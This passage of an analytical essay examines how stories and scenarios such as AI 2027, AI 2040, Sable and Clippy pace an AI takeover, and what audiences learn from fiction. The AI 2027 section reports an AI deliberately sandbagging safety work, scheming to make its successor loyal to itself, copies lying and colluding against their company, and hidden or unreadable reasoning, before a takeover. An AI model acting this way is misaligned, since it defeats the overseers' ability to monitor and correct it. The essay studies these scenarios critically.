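The critic accepted most of the points about lumps and doubling, but still expected a new method to work badly at first. The critic seems to have the better argument here. The reply shows that a leap like Sable's could happen, but not that one is likely, and it doesn't explain the missing rivals. The critic explained the choice as a way to make the story simpler and easier to write.

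Gwern's story has a similar gap. A commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a critique of the story, found it "somewhat implausible" that a single engineer could train Clippy in a world without many specialised AIs of similar size. The commenter supposed that the story's regulations must somehow prevent companies from training larger models.

One breakthrough, one company and one machine are far easier to follow than twenty companies whose systems improve by a few per cent a month. An author can therefore be drawn to a sudden leap for the sake of the story, as well as to a long war. Bostrom's idea of good-story bias is usually used to argue that people underrate abrupt and hopeless disasters. But in these two cases, the authors may have made the disaster more abrupt than their own evidence supports because it was easier to narrate that way.

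### What the authors gave up in readers

"Answer" lost nothing by being short. It first appeared in a hardcover collection, *Angels and Spaceships*, and editors reprinted it for decades. Author Wars' *Answer*, a bibliography page, lists sixteen translated titles in about ten languages between 1957 and 1992. A one-page story takes up almost no space in an anthology and almost none of a reader's time. But it is too short to be a book or a film by itself, so it will always need to be part of a larger work.

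Williams did worse at first. His novel, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, went unpublished for eight years before it appeared on Kuro5hin, a discussion site popular with programmers, and later through a print-on-demand company. Williams says that he "never tried very hard to publish it", partly because he disagreed with its gloomy view of people and technology. Its scenes of extreme sex and violence, about which he warns readers on his own site, would also have put off many publishers whatever its pace. The delay therefore can't simply be blamed on the lack of a battle for humanity. In its first few months online, the novel brought him hundreds of emails, and publicity for the printed edition claimed more than 10,000 downloads.

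Gwern first posted the Clippy story as a reply in a forum thread, then moved it to a personal website. A listener made an audio version that lasts an hour and five minutes. Publishing online let Gwern use hidden links and empty headings, which a magazine might have refused, but it also meant that most of the first readers already cared about AI. To get the jokes, readers need to know what it is like when a reviewer asks for error bars. Someone without that background would find the story hard to follow at any pace.

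The Sable chapters reached far more people, in a book that became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its readers bought it for an argument about whether humanity will survive, which the story illustrates, so its sales are weak evidence of how well a novel about Sable would sell.

The lack of a human protagonist is probably the biggest drawback. Lawrence and Caroline are the only people readers get to know in these four works, and they are the reason Williams could continue for 175 pages. Gwern's researcher is a running joke, and Dwar Ev does little more than throw a switch. A film studio adapting Clippy or Sable would have nobody to cast as the lead and would most likely invent an engineer who finds out in time, which would restore the contest missing from the original stories.

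### How rare are such stories?

These four works show that fiction includes takeovers without a contest, but not how common such stories are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a broader list called *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, which readers can filter by scenario tags such as "government project", "brain emulations" and "fast takeoff".

A separate tag for fast takeoff suggests that the compilers knew of enough such stories to make the category useful. But the share of works with that tag is not a reliable estimate of the share in fiction generally. AI Impacts calls the collection incomplete. The collection mixes well-known entertainment with drafts from AI Impacts' own Vignettes Project, whose authors write about the future and then revise in response to comments on realism. AI Impacts found the traditional fiction by asking for suggestions on social media,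 and it generally includes a work only if someone at the organization judges it plausible or evocative enough to be worth considering.

All of this favours stories that people who worry about AI already like, and these people are unusually interested in fast takeoff. Fast-takeoff stories may therefore make up a much larger share of the list than they would of a library. The list could also undercount them, since many entries are unfinished and may lack a tag they deserve. The tag describes takeoff, not takeover or contest, so a film in which an AI becomes superintelligent overnight and then fights a ten-year war could carry it.

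Gwern ends the Clippy story with a second, much shorter list, of nine works of fiction related to takeoff. At least four of them first appeared on blogs or forums where people discuss AI risk. The others include *Accelerando*, "The Last Question" and Ted Chiang's "Understand", in which a drug makes a man superintelligent and he ends up in a duel with another man like him. Chiang's story has a fast takeoff but still has a contest, because the hero faces an equal.

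Both lists are consistent with the idea that uncontested takeovers are uncommon in commercial fiction and easier to publish online, but neither can establish it. A fair count would need works chosen without regard to pace, perhaps at random from a library catalogue, and human readers to judge whether anyone in each story had a chance.

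## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a forecast and a plan told as stories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) dates almost every step of its scenario, so it is easier to prove wrong than Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which never gives the year Sable takes over. Published on 3 April 2025, it is a forecast written as a future history. It starts in mid-2025, goes through 2027 month by month, and then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other a small group of people keeps control of it. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

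The non-profit AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The new work is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### The vote that splits the story

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up work on the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company's written rules. An older system finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been doing them badly on purpose. In October, someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to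 decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, which covers much of the Earth with factories and releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

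In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, questions them separately, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read. By 2030 people are settling the solar system under a world government that America controls.

The takeover in the race ending lasts about four months, counting from Agent-4's sabotage to the end of December. Most of the deaths come two and a half years after the point of no return, when hardly anyone suspects a problem.

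### Words per month

The figures below are approximate, and they leave out the footnotes and the boxes of technical explanation.

| Story time | Words per month, race ending | Words per month, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to December 2026 | 100 | Same text |
| January to July 2027 | 360 | Same text |
| August and September 2027 | 900 | Same text |
| October 2027 | 1,060 | 1,170 |
| November and December 2027 | 580 | 440 |
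| 2028 | 50 | 250 |
| 2029 | 40 | 30 |

The narration in AI 2027 slows about tenfold between 2026 and October 2027, when the committee votes. But the vote takes one sentence, and the arguments before the committee take about 140 words. Nobody on the committee has a name or a line of dialogue. Even in October, 250 words cover about a week, while in a typical modern novel they cover half an hour. The whole scenario is told in summary, which makes it much closer to Stapledon's fiction than to a thriller.

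September is by far the slowest month before the vote, at about 3,400 words including the boxes, which are pauses in Genette's terms. One long box explains how Agent-4 came to have the wrong goals.

The simplest explanation for the slowing is that more happens each month. By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms (the methods for training and running AI) every week. Relative to that progress, the story speeds up, from roughly 1,600 words per year of progress in January to about 200 in September.

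This doesn't explain the pace after 2027, when the AIs are faster still but get far fewer words. The race ending covers 2028 in about 600 words and later describes the killing of nearly all of humanity in fewer than fifty. The slowdown ending, where people still have decisions to make, spends about 3,000 words on 2028. They argue over whether to bargain with China or try to beat it, and over whether both presidential candidates should get the same help from AI. After the election, this ending speeds up too.

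The amount of space therefore seems to depend on how many choices people have left, as the explanation based on doubt predicts. There is also a less literary reason for the difference. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people are more likely to lose control by default, so an ending in which people keep it has to explain more steps.

### Calculated dates and invented turning points

Kokotajlo and his co-authors calculated the main dates starting from work by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling keeps getting faster, AIs could complete software tasks that would take a person years, with 80 per cent reliability, by March 2027. After allowing for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, they made 2027 one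 of the most likely years for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

They then estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach each later milestone, and how much AI would speed them up. In simplified form,

Time to the next milestone = time with human researchers only / average speed-up from AI

A speed-up of 1.5 means a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. In *AI 2027*, the speed-up in algorithm research rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. It would be higher if OpenBrain had enough computing power to run all its AIs' experiments. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December, so the takeoff lasts nine months, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

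The forecast behind AI 2027 is much less precise than the story, which has monthly headings and so has to choose one speed for events. AI 2027 says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and comments from more than a hundred people. The authors credit the exercises with improving their general grasp of the strategy, rather than with specific events.

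Other features look more like storytelling. One company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months. AI 2027 uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one, but this also gives readers just one laboratory to follow. The leak reveals a secret known to a few people to Congress, foreign governments and the public all at once. The committee's ten members then settle in one vote a question that might have taken many firms and agencies several months, and humanity survives if two of them change their minds.

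The time pressure in AI 2027 comes from DeepCent, China's leading company, which is two months behind OpenBrain. Whenever researchers propose a pause, someone can reply that it would give China the lead. AI 2027 does estimate each side's share of the world's computing power, and such a rivalry is plausible. But the two-month gap also suits the plot, because with a two-year lead OpenBrain could pause without falling behind.

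AI 2027 developed its race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well, and tried to follow the most likely path to one from the same starting point. Printing the two endings side by side can suggest that they are equally likely, which AI 2027 never claims. It also had to include a reminder that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation.

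### Does detail make a forecast worse?

Every event added to a story makes the whole story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If ten events each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all ten happening is only about 11 per cent. But people often judge a story more likely when it includes more events. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, although the two events together could not be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which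 made the break easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* is full of such causes. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of its authors, Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says it is still valuable to work through a future in detail, even an unlikely one. The authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

They give several reasons for including so much detail. Working out a complete picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. They compare this with the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Specific predictions also let people check later who was right. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In an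 introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo says he had meant to continue that story to human-level AI but "chickened out". He hopes the new one will "rhyme with reality".

This is a good defence of writing the scenario, but a weaker one of how people read it, because someone who finishes the race ending will probably remember the spies, the leak and the vote better than the warning that it is one of many possible futures.

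Much of AI 2027's argument would survive if China never stole Agent-2, but the argument depends more on how the AIs think. In the scenario, OpenBrain's systems stop reasoning in English in early 2027 and use long lists of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 notes that other developments could have a similar effect, such as AIs learning to hide messages in innocent-looking text. But it concedes that if the AIs that take over the research still think mostly in honest English, people will notice bad behaviour much more easily, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Anyone who uses the race ending to judge the danger therefore has to multiply by the probability that the AIs stop thinking mostly in honest English.

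### Keeping score against the calendar

Kokotajlo and his co-authors claimed that the dates in AI 2027 were likely, whereas James Cameron made no such claim about 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in Terminator 2. AI 2027 also includes numerical predictions. It predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. For the end of 2026, it predicts that the American stock market will be up 30 per cent on the year and that 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington. Readers will be able to check both predictions by January 2027.

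Some of the predictions are harder to grade. OpenBrain is fictional, so a grader has to decide which real company's revenue to compare with OpenBrain's $35 billion for 2026. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much AI speeds up a company's private research.

When the AI Futures team graded their predictions for 2025, they put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later reportedly raised this to about 75 per cent. If those rates simply continued from publication, the main dates would move as follows:

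| Milestone | In the scenario | At 65 per cent of the pace | At 75 per cent of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Spring 2028 | Late 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2028 |

This is only arithmetic. Most of the speed in the scenario comes from AIs improving AIs, so a world that is behind the scenario's schedule before this starts might later catch up or fall further behind.

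The authors had expected their dates to be somewhat early. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the scenario shows roughly the mode of their forecasts, the single most likely date, while their medians were later. The median is the date by which they thought an event had a 50 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster might think 2027 more likely than any other year, give it a 20 per cent chance, and still have a median of 2030. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. He told AXRP that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

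People who knew mainly the title missed much of this. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that one of the scenario's creators had moved the date back and that a White House adviser was annoyed. Marcus had already called the scenario "a work of fiction" and wished people would take it less seriously. His criticism of the date is partly fair, because naming a forecast after a year invites readers to treat that year as the prediction. But the forecast included a later median from the start, and some slippage doesn't refute it.

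Revisions since then have gone in both directions. In July 2025, changes to the model moved the median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. *AI 2027* started from about this rate, but its scenario needs the doubling to keep getting faster. By the summer, the team was using 2030 as the year superintelligence would arrive in *AI 2040* if governments did nothing.

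Alexander is more impressed by what the scenario got right. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, credits it with predicting the rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026. He is judging his own team's work, but the scenario does have a chapter for early 2026 called "Coding Automation". Successes like this mainly show that the authors extended existing trends well. They are weak evidence about whether an AI would sabotage safety research or whether officials would trust it anyway. The authors consider their forecast much better grounded through 2026 than after it.

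The forecast of a nine-month takeoff also hasn't been tested yet. Even if a superhuman coder arrived a year late, it could take nine months to become superintelligent, or ten years.

### A slow plan with very fast growth

Four of the five people behind *AI 2027* wrote *AI 2040* with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. Alexander is not a named author, but he introduced the plan on his blog as a wish list and a positive vision. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's main proposals as slowing down the research, making AI companies reveal more about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries. America and China sign a deal, which each side can verify, banning runaway self-improvement by AI. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their notes on an interview with Kokotajlo that the roughly ten extra years are for learning to make AI safe, sharing its benefits and keeping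 power from concentrating in a few hands.

*AI 2040* covers about 160 months, from its publication to 2040. Narrating that period at the pace *AI 2027* uses for October 2027 would take around 180,000 words, the length of two ordinary novels, so a document of readable length has to pass over most of that period quickly. The plan's most dramatic decision, the deal between the two governments, also has to come before 2030, because otherwise there would be nothing left to delay. After the deal, the plan depends on inspections and research that must keep working year after year, which are much harder to make into a story.

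The decade would feel fast to anyone living through it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with about half now. In *Manna*, robots take decades to reduce employment that much.

The growth figures don't quite agree with each other. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote that has the world economy growing about 200 times larger during the 2030s. (The footnote actually says "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader rightly takes for a slip.) Growth of 200 times in ten years is about 70 per cent a year:

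200^(1/10) ≈ 1.7

Doubling every year for ten years would instead multiply the economy by 1,024. The figure in the interview may be rounded up, or may describe only the fastest years. Either rate is far beyond anything in economic history. Christiano defines a fast takeoff by how suddenly economic growth speeds up, so a plan to slow AI down could still include one.

The authors reportedly give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. That is low for a forecast, but a plan with those odds could still be worth trying if the alternatives are worse and trying it makes it more likely. Critics also can't score *AI 2040* the way they can score *AI 2027*, because its advice could be good even if governments ignore it. They can test its economic model and its claim that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, though they may have to wait until 2030 to test that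 claim.

Readers so far have mostly questioned the politics. One forum commenter couldn't tell whom such documents are for and suspected that much of *AI 2040* was too strange to persuade a policymaker. The reader who spotted the slip in the footnote admired the detail and had never seen anyone map out the chain of events so fully. But that reader thought the plan assumed that by 2028 political leaders would share the safety community's view of AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China. Most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects.

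A more drastic option would be to dismantle the industry that supplies AI chips. Governments willing to sign Plan A might be willing to do that too. One difficulty is that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of legal data centres, could give its owner a real advantage if there were none.

The same reader also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in a plan where voters fear them and both presidential candidates compete to sound tough. The government has the legal powers, and a takeover would be an easy promise to explain at a rally. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which shares some authors with the plan, the president does part of this, using the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five of OpenBrain's competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power.

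## What audiences learn about speed from films and stories: the experiments

Someone who reads *AI 2027* or watches *Terminator 2* could come away believing a false fact, such as that one company supplies most of the American military's computers. They could also come to think an AI takeover is more likely than they had supposed, or expect a real takeover to last months or minutes because the one in the story did.

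Experiments give good evidence that stories teach people false facts, and some evidence that picturing an event makes it seem more likely. The evidence on speed is much weaker. The closest studies are of a film about climate change, and the best-known experiment on AI films and public opinion covered weapons, not time.

### False facts from stories and history films

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that made correct and incorrect claims about the real world. A character might say, wrongly, that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test. The correct claims helped them answer, but the readers also repeated the false ones, and often believed they had known these answers before the experiment.

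The effect is hard to prevent. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, note that readers pick up errors even when these contradict well-known facts. Marsh, Balota and Roediger, in *Learning facts from fiction*, found that healthy older adults do this too, not just students. In the experiments reported in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), neither warning students about errors nor giving them stories simple enough for eleven-year-olds made a difference. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error helped somewhat.

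In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues had 54 psychology undergraduates (Education Week, 2009) watch clips from history films and study accurate texts on the same subjects. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on others. A week later, the students took a test on the texts. Seeing a clip improved their memory by about half for points on which film and text agreed. When the two disagreed, students gave the film's version up to half the time, and the British Psychological Society reports that they wrongly remembered reading it in the text.

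A general reminder that popular films can be inaccurate didn't help the students who received it. Telling other students exactly which detail was wrong removed the error's effect completely, according to WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*. Scientific American's *We're Only Human* explains that these students had labelled the film's version as false in their memories. In a later study by Umanath, Butler and Marsh, also called *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, viewers who were told to look for the mistakes themselves still learned the errors.

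A history teacher can give that kind of specific warning because historical records contain the correct detail. There is no such record for the length of an AI takeover, since none has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one would take days or decades. An honest warning about its length can therefore only be general, and general warnings failed in these experiments.

It is less clear that people learn durations the way they learn facts. The stories and clips contained explicit errors, but many films give no explicit duration for their events. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* gives so few dates that attentive viewers could disagree about whether it covers weeks or months.

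### Picturing an event

In 1978, the psychologist John Carroll published two experiments on imagination and probability. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than the others did. He found a similar effect when people imagined how a university football team's season would go. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

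How easily people can imagine an event seems to affect how likely they think it is more than the act of imagining it does. Steven Sherman and colleagues reported in 1985 that people who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. This supports Bostrom's good-story bias. It also suggests that someone who struggles to picture a slow catastrophe, such as ministries gradually handing their budgets to software, may conclude that it won't happen.

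None of this shows that imagining an event teaches people how fast it would happen. Everyone in Carroll's first experiment knew the date of the election, so imagining the result could change which outcome they expected but not when they expected it.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Roland Emmerich's film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, compresses climate change into days. A scientist warns politicians that in perhaps a hundred or a thousand years, global warming could shut down the ocean circulation that carries heat to the North Atlantic. The circulation then collapses almost at once, a wave floods Manhattan, and storms freeze much of the northern hemisphere. The National Science Foundation (2004) funded an American study to test whether the film would lead people to think of climate change as abrupt catastrophe rather than gradual warming.

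Anthony Leiserowitz ran that study and reported it in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). He surveyed the American public a week before the film's release and again four weeks later, and compared people who had seen it with people who hadn't. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, gave the same filmgoers in Norwich nearly identical questionnaires before and after the film. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, also questioned the same filmgoers before and after, in six German cities. The American figures in the table come from Leiserowitz's later essay *The Day After Tomorrow*.

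| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared | Viewers and non-viewers in a national survey | 301 filmgoers, before and after | 1,118 filmgoers, before and after |
| Concern | 83% of viewers concerned about global warming, 72% of non-viewers | Up from 4.20 to 4.39 on a 5-point scale | 56% called climate change extremely dangerous to humanity, before and after |
| Likelihood | Viewers were readier to believe in a Gulf Stream shutdown or a new ice age | Sudden change as in the film rated 4.34 on an 8-point scale, asked only afterwards | "Very probable" as a description of climate change fell from 42% to 26% |
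| Timing or speed | Viewers had a different idea of how climate change works | Likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an 8-point scale | 8% of written answers about what people had learned mentioned speed |

The British result on timing is surprising. A film in which the climate collapses within days might have persuaded people that they would live to see climate change, but it made them slightly less sure of it. The fall was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). The question also combines two beliefs:

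P(I will experience it) = P(it happens) × P(it happens in my lifetime, if it happens)

The answer falls if viewers come to doubt that the climate will change or to think the change is further off. The question doesn't distinguish between the two, but Lowe and colleagues' interviews suggest that disbelief was important. A month after the film, eleven of the filmgoers took part in discussion groups. One said, "I don't believe any of the timescales", and asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day. Others thought that gradual or minor change was more likely.

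The German researchers had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, but it seemed less probable to viewers afterwards. They suggest that viewers had pictured slow warming, saw sudden cold instead, and became less sure about climate change as a whole. They call this explanation "highly speculative", but it fits the Norwich interviews. In the German study, 79 per cent of viewers thought the film was exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, so they had not simply dismissed it.

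Some viewers did learn about speed. Reusswig and colleagues quote one who answered that climate change "can go faster than one thinks". The 8 per cent figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted answers about rapid drops in temperature in a separate category for cold.

The American and European studies asked different questions about likelihood, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Leiserowitz asked about particular events in the film, such as a new ice age, while the German researchers asked about climate change in general. When the German researchers asked which consequences of climate change were most dangerous, their results looked more like his. After the film, the share of viewers who chose cold spells rose by 20 percentage points and the share who chose rising seas rose by 11. The shares who chose heat, drought and food shortages, which the film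 leaves out, all fell. A film can apparently draw attention to the dangers it shows while viewers become more doubtful about the general problem.

German viewers also became more hopeful. The share who thought that humanity could still hold back climate change rose from 45 per cent before the film to 55 per cent afterwards, although its characters have no time to prevent anything. If AI films have a similar effect, a story about humanity losing a war against AI could leave viewers more confident that people would have a chance in a real one.

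The comparison between viewers and non-viewers has a weakness, because people chose whether to see the film. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but viewers may still have been more interested in the subject beforehand. In Germany, 36 per cent of filmgoers gave the climate as a reason for coming. The European studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people before and after the film, but neither had a control group, and answering a question twice in one evening can change the answer.

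The evidence on how long the changes lasted is poor. In Norwich, people in the discussion groups said their concern had given way to everyday matters within a month. The German researchers reached 101 of their viewers by telephone about four weeks later. Of these, 48 had called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it, and 33 on the telephone, so most of the drop remained. Leiserowitz ran another survey after four months to look for lasting effects, but his essay doesn't give the results.

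### Experiments on AI

In a 2018 survey experiment on science fiction and autonomous weapons, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may not have caused this opposition, because an experimenter can remind people of films before asking a question but can't control which ones they have watched over a lifetime. People who already dislike armed robots may choose different films or remember them better. Opposition to autonomous weapons also doesn't show whether someone thinks a machine takeover would last an hour or thirty years.

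In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that a brief text can affect concern about AI, but headlines have no plot, and Hoes and Gilardi did not compare a fast catastrophe with a slow one.

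### One evening and a lifetime of films

The good-story bias is supposed to build up over years, from hundreds of films and novels, so a single viewing may be too weak a test. One person in Norwich expected their concern about the climate to fade "until the next thing triggers it", and a regular supply of AI films could provide similar triggers. Research on television viewing gives some idea of what long exposure does. From the 1970s, George Gerbner and his colleagues argued that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as more violent, closer to how it appears on screen. When Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined two decades of such studies in 1997, they found an average correlation of about 0.09 between how much people watched and how closely their beliefs matched television. The correlation is small, and some of it may come from other differences between heavy and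 light viewers.

Years of television might teach people about violence because most programmes show a lot of it. Stories about AI vary in speed. Skynet needs an hour or two, Samaritan about a year, and the managers in *Player Piano* an entire war. The stories are much more consistent in showing a contest, so a lifetime of them might teach people to expect time to fight back, but not how much.

Prior beliefs probably matter too. The German explanation assumes that viewers already had a firm picture of slow warming, which the film contradicted. Many people have no comparable picture of an AI takeover, so they might accept a film's timetable more readily. AI researchers, unlike students taking a general knowledge test, have arguments and data to compare with a story. But knowledge alone doesn't protect people from false details in fiction, and researchers haven't settled how fast a takeover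 would happen.

Theory doesn't fill these gaps. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a review of the research, concludes that there is not yet a unified account of how people process fiction differently from fact. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether audiences process a duration in a story like a fact, an image or a mood.

### The same takeover at two speeds

A direct test would use one story in two versions. In the story, an AI in a regional power company starts deceiving its operators, takes control of other networks, and becomes impossible to shut down. This takes three days in one version and three years in the other. Both versions have the same actors, scenes, running time and ending, and differ only in the captions and a few lines of dialogue. Researchers would assign viewers to a version at random and show a third group an unrelated film of the same length.

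The main question would be about warning time: "Suppose an AI system tried to take control from people. How long would there be between the first public sign and the moment when nobody could stop it?" Viewers would answer it a week or two before seeing the film, straight afterwards, and again six weeks later. The first round would come early so that the question doesn't give away the purpose on the day. In a separate question, viewers would say how likely they think such an attempt is, which avoids the difficulty with the Norwich question. They would also say how long the events in the film lasted, because viewers who didn't notice the duration cannot have learned it.

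The answers would run from minutes to decades, so it makes sense to compare them as ratios:

Effect = average log₁₀(warning time) after the slow version − average log₁₀(warning time) after the fast version

An effect of 0.3 means that people who saw the slow version expect about twice as much warning. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, which is a factor of ten, about 175 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 1.5-fold difference would take about 500 per version. The study would need that many people at the six-week follow-up, so the researchers would have to pay participants to come back. In the German study, fewer than one in ten viewers remained for the telephone interviews.

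If viewers of the fast version expected less warning than viewers of the slow one, and still did six weeks later, that would be good evidence that stories affect how fast people expect a catastrophe to unfold. If viewers of the fast version expected more warning than before, they would have rejected a timetable they found absurd, as some people in Norwich did. If both versions changed the answers by the same amount compared with the unrelated film, something other than pace would be responsible.

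The most likely explanation is the fight between people and the AI, and two more versions of the story could test this. The takeover would again last three days in one and three years in the other, but nobody would discover it in time to resist. If viewers expect more warning after watching people fight back, regardless of how long the takeover lasts, then fiction misleads them mainly about having a chance to respond. The researchers could also show some people four stories at the same speed over several months to see whether the effect grows, and repeat the whole test with professional AI forecasters.

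## Did story pace shape the debate on how fast AI will advance?

In the debate over how fast AI will advance, each side has accused the other of taking its expectations from films. One side says stories make a sudden defeat by AI seem unlikely, while the other says the sudden defeat is itself a film plot.

### A long war or a turning point

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story of Sable, made the first accusation in 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time when he tried to introduce the topic of advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He quotes Bostrom's remark that sudden extinction would make a dull film. He adds that a listener who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies beating humans after a long struggle, when the real danger might be a superintelligence that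 wins almost at once.

Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat a film as something like a historical case, as if its events had happened on some other planet. When he asks them to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He doesn't think they mistake films for prophecy, since nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997.

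He also argues that correcting for particular distortions is not enough, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero carries a weapon into an alien spacecraft, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. An author can make characters ignorant but can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event.

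A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* is one of an enormous number of possible futures. Yudkowsky gives an illustrative figure of 100 bits, which would make it one possibility in about 10³⁰. A person would need 98 of those 100 bits of evidence just to show that this future deserves attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in pods has skipped that evidence. The same objection applies to any detailed story of a fast takeover, including the one Yudkowsky published eighteen years later.

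The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the second accusation in 2024, in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. He begins with *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing, who helped break German codes in the Second World War. In the film, Turing realises in a bar that German messages contain predictable phrases, races back to his machine and breaks the code in less than three minutes. In reality, codebreakers already knew that method, and Turing's improvements took months. His team in the film has about six people, but thousands worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

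Lee finds the same simplifications in predictions of a fast takeoff: one turning point, when an AI begins to improve itself, and one all-powerful machine. He argues that self-improvement had already begun without any such moment. Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models described more than thirty uses of earlier or related Llama models to filter or generate training data. The human workforce also grew much larger as AI helped more, with the paper crediting 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2.

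He also doubts there would be only one powerful machine. A single copy of a model can't make efficient use of all the computing power available, just as sixty men can't dig a hole in one second even if one man can dig it in sixty. A company therefore has a reason to run many copies for many customers, who could ask their AIs to protect them from a hostile one. This defence works only if those AIs are on the customers' side. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 work together against the company that runs them.

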